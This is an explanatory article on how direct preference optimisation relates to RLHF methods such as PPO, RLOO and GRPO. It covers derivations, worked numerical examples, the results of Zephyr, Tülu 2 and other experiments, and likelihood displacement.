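Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form doesn't limit which preferences or optimal policies they can represent, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Among all the rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward.

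### The loss

The third step puts the rearranged reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

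The sum that nobody could compute has disappeared.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. DPO therefore trains a reward model whose optimal policy is the network itself, so it needs no separate reinforcement learning stage.

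For each preference pair, DPO needs the log probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log probabilities before training starts and then unload it. Lambert estimates in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, that this halves peak memory use. DPO therefore needs one or two models in memory, compared with PPO's four. It also generates no text during training.

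The cancelled term, $\beta\log Z$, is also a valid baseline for REINFORCE because it is the same for every response to a prompt. At the optimum, every response's reshaped reward equals $\beta\log Z$ (0.56 for both responses in the example), so subtracting this baseline leaves zero for every response. Rafailov and colleagues argue that leaving the term out can make the policy gradient noisy, and that PPO's value model estimates it but can be hard to train. DPO avoids the estimate by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

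### The gradient and its weight

Let $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, so that a pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $u$ involves only the policy's log probabilities. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

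(The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid. The version in its main text, given here, is the correct one.)

A gradient descent step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front scales the step by the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the rejected response would have won. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When training begins, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 lower.

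With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a lead of 3 means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{30}$. Small changes in token probabilities can produce this factor because the responses are long. If each has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise every token probability in the preferred response by about 8% and lower every one in the rejected response by about 7%.

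The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient, so without it nothing would hold the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. A log probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering that of rejected responses indefinitely. On Reddit posts, the model wrote summaries that consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

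Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster.

### Is this gradient ascent on the RLHF objective?

Lambert describes DPO as gradient ascent in his textbook, but he gave a better description on a slide in his May 2024 lecture, where he called DPO and PPO "very different optimizers".

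Since $J = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, gradient ascent on the objective would reduce the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, which is an average over the policy's own responses. DPO instead reduces the mismatch between predicted and recorded choices, averaged over stored pairs.

The two-response example is small enough to compare them exactly. As before, $p = \sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of the better response. Suppose that people choose between the two responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the better one wins a share $\sigma(1)$ of comparisons, or 73%. The slopes that the two methods follow are

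$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(1-\beta\theta) \qquad\qquad -\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{d\theta} = \beta\,\big(\sigma(1) - \sigma(\beta\theta)\big)$$

Both slopes are positive when $\theta$ is below $1/\beta$, zero at $1/\beta$ and negative above it, so both methods move toward the same policy. At every other value of $\theta$ the slopes differ, and their ratio changes with $\theta$, so one function is not a rescaled copy of the other.

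Minimising DPO's loss maximises the objective only under certain conditions, including that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can represent $\pi^*$. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that $\pi^*$ need not minimise DPO's loss when such a condition fails, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines policies with a limited set of parameters.

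The difference also affects what $\beta$ does. PPO measures the KL divergence on each batch and penalizes it. DPO's loss doesn't measure divergence, and $\beta$ only sets how much the reward changes for a given change in log probabilities. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static because $\beta$ fixes it in advance. This holds at the loss's minimum, but a run that stops early can end at a different distance.

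### The experiments of May 2023

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The PPO baselines varied widely in strength.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, given the first two to eight tokens of a real review. A sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so the true reward was known. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and ranked them with the classifier, producing six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs across all the methods, varying how far each could move from the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the true reward and the KL divergence.

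DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. No policy can earn more reward at a given divergence than one of the form $\pi^*$. PPO with the true reward had those same policies as its optimum, so it fell short because of poor optimisation, not because of the objective or the reward model. The team had implemented PPO carefully, normalising its rewards, tuning its settings and using large batches of 1,024 samples.

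DPO also worked well, at least for the length of these runs, on labels that did not fit its theory's assumptions. The response that the classifier scored higher won every comparison, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the worse response sometimes wins. When the labels never vary, widening the gap in implicit reward always lowers the DPO loss, so in principle no finite gap minimises it.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. As the temperature rose and the choice of tokens became more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of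 the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The team had barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO.

A four-point lead is small, and the choice of judge affected the result. The figures below show how often DPO at temperature 0.25 beat PPO at temperature 0 in a direct comparison.

| Judge | DPO's win rate against PPO |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 58% |
| GPT-4, asked for a precise and concise summary | 54% |
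| GPT-4, asked only which summary covers the main points better | 47% |

The human figure comes from 272 responses, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. The team used the prompt about concision for its main results because, without it, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

The same human study suggests that PPO had not improved the model much. Raters preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's best ones 43% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a much wider gap between PPO and supervised training on this dataset, though they used different models and a different comparison.

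The team also tested both Reddit-trained models on summarising news articles, without further training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. This was early evidence that training on a fixed set of preference pairs can generalise at least as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

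The third task was dialogue, where the team could not get a useful comparison with PPO. The data was Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses with a human preference. No SFT model was available, so the team made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, then applied DPO. For PPO, they used a public model that someone else had trained on the same conversations. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B without fine-tuning.

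The paper "Direct Preference Optimization" used a rough substitute for PPO, which sampled 128 responses from the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which requires a lot of computation. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the ones that people had chosen in the dataset. Some of GPT-4's verdicts were generous. Asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model described African Americans as the dominant racial group in the United States at the time and rambled until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 preferred this response, for its detail, to a short reply that asked what the essay was about.

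The paper showed that DPO worked on real preference data with little tuning. Its evidence that DPO was better than PPO was good for the sentiment task, modest for summarisation and absent for dialogue. It did not compare DPO with plain REINFORCE.

### Low learning rates, Zephyr and Tülu 2

Sequence Likelihood Calibration, which Lambert considers the first method of this kind, came before DPO but never caught on. DPO took several months to catch on, although Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that many groups wanted it to work because it removed the need to train a reward model. Lambert's later post *Tülu 3* says that no clearly influential DPO models appeared until the autumn of 2023, and that the breakthroughs all depended on finding a lower learning rate.

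The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step. About $5\times10^{-7}$ became standard for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had used $10^{-6}$, only twice as high. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses much higher rates, so groups that carried over their SFT settings would have set the DPO rate far too high. In the first influential DPO model, the SFT rate was 40 times the DPO rate.

That model was Zephyr-7B, from a team at the AI company Hugging Face. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by various other models and rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The feedback therefore came from an AI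 system rather than people, and none of it concerned Zephyr's own responses. Training took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, scored 6.86. To see which training stage was responsible, Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions of Zephyr, with one pass over the data in each stage. They also tested these versions on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

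| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |

Imitating the preferred responses made the model worse, so the improvement on MT-Bench came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. DPO's gain on AlpacaEval in this test was smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points. DPO without SFT failed badly, partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

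After a single pass over the training pairs, the model already ranked nearly all of them correctly, a sign of severe overfitting. Tunstall and colleagues expected this to harm performance, but their best model came from three passes. Longer DPO training hurt only when the SFT stage had also run for more than one pass.

A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied nearly the same recipe to Llama 2 models of three sizes to produce Tülu 2. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, was the biggest model anyone had publicly trained with DPO. The team found that the low learning rate was necessary for stable training, and they were surprised that Zephyr's settings worked at every size. The table gives scores before and after DPO on AlpacaEval, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and TydiQA (questions in several languages).

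| Parameters | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO made the models much better at producing answers that GPT-4 rated highly and left their general knowledge unchanged. But it made the larger models much worse at multilingual question answering, enough to lower the 70-billion-parameter model's average across all the tests. The chat scores also call for some caution, because GPT-4 rated the training data for both Zephyr and Tülu 2 and then judged the results. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers and to models trained on its own output.

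These two models made DPO popular. Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct, and NVIDIA used DPO or a variant for Nemotron-4 340B. Lambert dates the real start of the debate over DPO versus PPO to Tülu 2. The new models could not settle it, because neither team had trained a PPO model from the same starting point on the same data.

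## The three updates compared on one worked example

The REINFORCE, PPO and DPO updates are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.544 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.296 |

The last column comes from the formula for $\pi^*$. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r}$ gives 1.359, 0.4 and 0.739, and dividing each by their sum, 2.498, gives the probabilities in the column. C is the best response, but the reference model rarely produces it, so the KL penalty keeps it less likely than A even under the optimal policy. The RLHF objective is 0.70 for the reference model and 0.92 for the optimal policy.

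The policy has one adjustable number per response, its *logit*, and a response's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Listing the logits in the order A, B, C, the gradient of A's log probability at the start is

$$\nabla\log\pi(A) = (1,0,0) - (0.5,\,0.4,\,0.1) = (0.5,\,-0.4,\,-0.1)$$

B's gradient has the same form, with the 1 in second place. Subtracting one from the other cancels the probabilities and leaves $(1,-1,0)$.

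### The first step

The exact policy gradient multiplies each response's probability by its reward minus the expected reward of 0.7, which gives $(0.15, -0.28, 0.13)$. The KL penalty has no effect yet because the policy still equals the reference model.

RLOO estimates this gradient from samples. Suppose it draws two responses and gets A and B. Each uses the other's reward as its baseline, so A has an advantage of 1 and B of −1. The step is

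$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla\log\pi(A) - \nabla\log\pi(B)\big) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$$

DPO instead takes a stored pair in which a labeller preferred A to B. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the step is $0.5\beta\,(1,-1,0)$, which is again $(0.5,-0.5,0)$.

RLOO's coefficient is half the reward gap and DPO's is half of $\beta$, so the steps have the same size only because the gap and $\beta$ are both 1 in this example. The steps point in the same direction whenever the labeller prefers the response with the higher reward.

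PPO would take a different step from the same two samples. If its value model correctly predicts a reward of 0.7, the advantages are 0.3 for A and −0.7 for B, and the step is $(0.25,-0.27,0.02)$. C's logit rises slightly even though C wasn't sampled, because B's reward was far below the prediction and some of the probability B loses goes to C.

RLOO's step also depends on which responses it happens to draw.

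| Two samples | Chance of drawing them | RLOO step |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| A and C | 0.10 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| B and C | 0.08 | (0, −1, 1) |
| The same response twice | 0.42 | (0, 0, 0) |

Averaging the steps, weighted by their probabilities, gives exactly $(0.15,-0.28,0.13)$. PPO's first steps average to the same vector. DPO's average step instead depends on which pairs are in the dataset and how often each appears.

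### Two kinds of regression

As training continues, the policy moves away from the reference model and the steps change size. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between A's and B's log-ratios to the reference:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

The gap in implicit reward between the two responses is then $\beta\Delta$. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from each reward, so the gap between its reshaped rewards is $(r_A - r_B) - \beta\Delta$. For DPO, suppose that many people label the pair and choose A with the Bradley–Terry probability $p = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.73$. A label for A pushes the logits along $(1,-1,0)$ with weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and a label for B pushes them the other way with weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Averaging over the labels, the two methods multiply $(1,-1,0)$ by

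$$c_{\mathrm{RLOO}} = \tfrac12\big[(r_A - r_B) - \beta\Delta\big] \qquad\qquad c_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\big[p - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

| $\Delta$ | RLOO coefficient | DPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −0.26 |

Both coefficients are zero at $\Delta = 1$, where the gap in implicit reward equals the true gap, and they have the same sign everywhere else. For a given pair, RLOO performs least-squares regression on the reward gap and DPO performs logistic regression on the choices. RLOO therefore requires the size of the gap as an input, while DPO estimates it from how often A wins, which is why it needs the Bradley–Terry model. RLOO's coefficient grows without limit as the error grows, but DPO's never exceeds $\beta$ in size, so a very inaccurate reward can do more harm in a single RLOO step than a wrong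 label can in a DPO step.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) orders RLHF methods by what they try to match: the optimal policy, the rewards, the differences between rewards, or the preferences. Each target requires less information about the reward than the one before. PPO tries to match the optimal policy, the squared error on reward gaps tries to match the differences between rewards, and DPO tries to match the preferences.

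One can also derive REINFORCE from the regression. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that at the optimum all responses to a prompt have the same reshaped reward. It penalises the squared difference between each pair of reshaped rewards and takes one gradient step, which gives REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as its baseline. The derivation does not require the responses to come from the current policy. However, it measures the log-ratios from the current policy, which changes after every step, so it does not by itself keep a long run near the original reference model.

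### From pairs to groups

The connection extends beyond two samples. For a group of $G$ responses with mean reward $\bar r$,

$$\frac1G\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big)$$

The left side is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. The right side sums over all pairs in the group, and each pair pushes the policy towards its better response in proportion to the reward gap. RLOO's gradient differs only by a constant factor.

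GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is popular for training on mathematics, where a program can check each answer and award 1 or 0. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* that, in this setting, GRPO raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones, much as DPO does with preferred and rejected responses. If GRPO learns mainly from this contrast, large groups should be unnecessary, so they tried groups of two. One right and one wrong answer then receive advantages of 1 and −1, and a pair with equal rewards has no effect.

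Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 and 16 responses. Training on pairs used one eighth as many responses as training on groups of 16, took 21% as long, and achieved 98.1% of the average score. Some individual gaps were larger. With 32 attempts at each problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the smaller models solved 47% of the problems after training on pairs and 56% after training on groups of 16. Pairs also become wasteful as a model improves. At 90% accuracy, only 18% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 81% of groups of 16. Wu and colleagues suggest drawing new samples when a pair is uninformative.

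The experiment is good evidence that comparing two fresh samples can achieve most of what a large group does. But it provides little evidence about DPO on stored data, because both versions of GRPO sampled from the model during training. The rewards were also binary. In the three-response example, GRPO with pairs would keep only the order of the rewards, as a preference label does, so it would give B and C the same advantages as B and A, even though the reward gap between B and C is twice as large.

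*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of any size. With binary rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO both add up differences between the gradients of better and worse responses, but with different positive weights. The equivalence is limited because the weights and the choice of pairs determine where training ends.

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, argue that GRPO discards information by reducing the many comparisons within a group to one advantage per response. The identity above weakens that argument, since the update already includes every pair. But GRPO lacks DPO's extra weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Yari and Koto added a DPO-style term to GRPO and trained three models on school mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose by 1.9 to 5.6 points on harder problems from the AMC competition, but changed by only 0.2 points in either direction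 on the test set that matched the training data.

### What happens when nobody has compared C

Suppose the preference dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and none with C. DPO raises A's logit and lowers B's by equal amounts until $\Delta = 1$, so each moves by 0.5. C's logit does not change.

| Policy | A | B | C | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
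| DPO on A–B pairs | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.086 | 0.78 |
| Optimum | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.296 | 0.92 |

DPO improves on the reference model but makes the best response, C, less likely. Raising A's logit increases the softmax denominator more than lowering B's logit decreases it, so C's probability falls.

This policy and the optimum have the same DPO loss, because any policy that makes A 3.4 times as likely as B minimises it, whether C's probability is 0.001 or 0.999. Gradient descent reaches this policy because it starts at the reference model and adjusts each response's logit separately. Adding comparisons of A with C would make the optimum the only solution. More generally, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution if every response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons.

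The outcome is worse if the dataset has only one comparison, which A won. Because the data don't show that B sometimes wins, DPO keeps increasing $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ reaches 6, the policy is $(0.988, 0.002, 0.010)$ and the objective has fallen to 0.37, well below the reference model's. Stopping early or using a low learning rate would limit this drop.

If RLOO used only stored copies of A and B, it would stop at the same policy as DPO, even with the true rewards, because its coefficient reaches zero at the same $\Delta$. REINFORCE's advantage in this example therefore comes entirely from sampling. At the start, two fresh samples have a 19% chance of including C, and that chance rises as C becomes more likely. Yao and colleagues also use a three-action example to show that REINFORCE can converge to a poor policy when its data come from an unsuitable distribution.

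### A reward model may not know C's value either

Sampling C helps only if its score is accurate, and the same A–B comparisons, when used to train a reward model, provide no direct evidence about C.

Suppose this reward model is as simple as the policy, with one adjustable score per response, all starting at 0. Training moves A's score to 0.5 and B's to −0.5, and leaves C's at 0. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective with those scores is $(0.706, 0.208, 0.086)$, which is exactly the policy DPO reached. Fresh samples bring no benefit here, because the reward model adds no information beyond what DPO learned.

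A real reward model is a neural network, which might have learned from other prompts what makes a response like C good, or might have learned something misleading. The table shows what happens if it correctly scores A at 1 and B at 0, and gives C various scores. The objective in the last column uses the true rewards.

| Score for C | Final probability of C | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.020 | 0.65 |
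| 0 | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.84 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.296 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.46 |

DPO gives the same result here as training with a reward model that estimates C's reward at 0.5. An estimate of 1 gives a better result, even though it is only half the true value. With an estimate of 4, the policy ends far below the reference model, because it produces C three times out of four and incurs a large KL penalty. REINFORCE and PPO can therefore beat DPO here if the reward model generalises well to responses outside the preference data, and can do worse if it does not. In practice, DPO's policy is also a neural network, so it can generalise from one prompt to another.

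### Where PPO's clip applies

PPO samples C as often as RLOO does, but its clip removes the incentive for large changes on any one batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising C's probability above 0.12 (a ratio of 1.2) no longer increases the first batch's objective. Neither does raising A's above 0.60 or lowering B's below 0.32.

The optimal probability of C is 0.296. If each batch raised C's probability by a factor of at most 1.2, reaching the optimum would take at least six batches, since $0.1\times1.2^5 = 0.249$ and $0.1\times1.2^6 = 0.299$. Clipping slows the policy's progress but doesn't change the optimum, where every advantage is zero and PPO stops updating the policy.

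The weight in DPO's gradient limits updates more gradually than PPO's clipping does. It depends on the total change from the reference model, whereas PPO's ratio starts again from 1 with each new batch.

### The updates in general

All of these methods adjust the log probabilities of particular responses, each with some weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compares training methods by where their data come from and by the coefficient on each gradient. The table below does the same and also compares memory and KL control. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and $u$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

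| Method | Source of responses | Weight on each log-probability gradient | Models in memory | How it controls KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Current policy | Reshaped reward minus the mean of the others' | Policy, reference, reward model | Penalty in the reward for the whole response |
| PPO | Policy at the start of the batch | Token's advantage times the probability ratio; zero where the clip applies | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | Penalty in each token's reward |
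| GRPO | Policy at the start of the batch | $(r_i-\bar r)/s$ times the ratio; zero where the clip applies | Policy, reference, and a reward model unless a program checks answers | Usually a separate term in the loss |
| DPO | Stored pairs | $+\beta\sigma(-u)$ for preferred, $-\beta\sigma(-u)$ for rejected | Policy, and the reference unless its log probabilities are saved | Through $\beta$ and the reference in the weight |

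### Likelihood displacement

In the three-response example, DPO on A–B pairs always makes A more likely, but in real models the preferred response often becomes less likely even while the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It can happen because the loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses. The probability taken from the preferred response must then go to responses that the loss does not cover.

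This cannot happen to A while each response has its own logit. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a change that lowers B can also lower A if the two are similar. We can show this by adjusting a single number $s$ instead of the three separate logits. Suppose that increasing $s$ by 1 lowers A's logit by 2 and B's by 3, and leaves C's unchanged. This widens the gap between A and B by 1, so DPO increases $s$ until $s$ reaches 1. The policy is then $(0.361, 0.106, 0.533)$. A's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.361, and C has become the most likely response.

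That might be welcome if C has a reward of 2, but DPO would do exactly the same if C were harmful and had a reward of −2. At the start, the exact policy gradient has a slope with respect to $s$ of 0.54 when C's reward is 2, so it moves $s$ in the same direction as DPO, and −0.34 when C's reward is −2, so it moves $s$ in the opposite direction. An RLOO step that happened to sample only A and B would make the same mistake as DPO, but later samples of C would correct it if the reward model gave C a low reward for being harmful.

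Razin and colleagues produced displacement in a setting almost as simple. They used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, with some of the probability going to "No" and "Never". These results show that displacement can occur without limited model capacity or the complications of training on many examples and long responses, which earlier explanations had proposed as causes.

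Their explanation depends on how a model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, its *hidden embedding*, and each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$ of its own. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. A DPO step moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so this movement changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

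$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the difference between their vectors may have little to do with disagreement and may even point towards "Yes". In the example with $s$, the changes of −2, −3 and 0 stand in for these inner products.

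For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. They tested the score by training models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr, with each set taken from a different part of the score's range. The preferred responses' log probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

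Displacement is often harmless. Zephyr and many other models improved with DPO, and a model loses nothing if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one. Lambert uses a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to show that the log probability of preferred responses can fall while the gap between them and the rejected responses widens.

Safety training gave a much worse result. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. When only one response in a pair was a refusal, it was the preferred one. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it fell similarly on test prompts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

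The refusal rate dropped because both models already refused most requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another that was very similar. Adding an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred responses, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. The models had written the responses themselves, so using a model's own samples is not enough to prevent displacement.

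RLOO would have taken no step on those pairs at the start of training if its reward had depended only on whether the model refused, because two refusals would have had equal rewards. DPO gives every pair the same initial weight of 0.5, however small the difference in quality. A separate reward model chose the preferred response in these ties, but Razin and colleagues found similar results when they chose at random. Random labels would cancel out over many comparisons of the same two responses, but each pair had only one label.

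## REINFORCE returns and PPO's parts are tested, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, DPO had shown that preference training could work without reinforcement learning. PPO was still the usual choice for training on fresh samples, although the studies that made it popular had not tested whether its value model and clip helped. In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere removed those parts one at a time and found that the models got better.

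### Why a pretrained model might not need PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a pretrained model already favours a few tokens at each step, and they measured this in a Llama model after SFT. Beyond the first token of a response, the most probable next token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens together had more than 90%. The gradient should therefore be less noisy than the vocabulary size suggests.

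This argument is only about degree, because the policy's samples still vary a great deal. If the most probable token always has a 60% chance of being sampled, the most probable 50-token response has a chance of about one in 100 billion.

The team also pointed out that the reward model scores only finished responses, and that adding a token to a text has a fixed result. One can therefore treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, as REINFORCE does. If noise was never a serious problem, PPO's value model introduces errors without providing a benefit.

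### Removing the parts one at a time

The first test varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO's advantages rely on the value model's intermediate predictions. The team trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) conversations with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase. At $\lambda = 1$, the value model serves only as a baseline.

Next they turned off PPO's clipping, and then removed the probability ratio too. Neither change did harm, and the reward rose slightly. Across all their experiments, PPO had clipped less than 5% of the loss on average. They took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little time to move away from the one that had generated the samples.

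These are direct tests, but they measured the training reward on one model and one dataset. The result for $\lambda$ also depends on the value model, because a poor value model would make low settings of $\lambda$ look bad even if a better one would have helped.

### RLOO and the win rates

With the value model gone, the method needs another baseline. RLOO samples $k$ responses to each prompt and estimates the gradient as

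$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty folded in. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last is the mean of the other three, which is 2, so its advantage is 4. The other advantages are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Leaving out a response's own reward makes its baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

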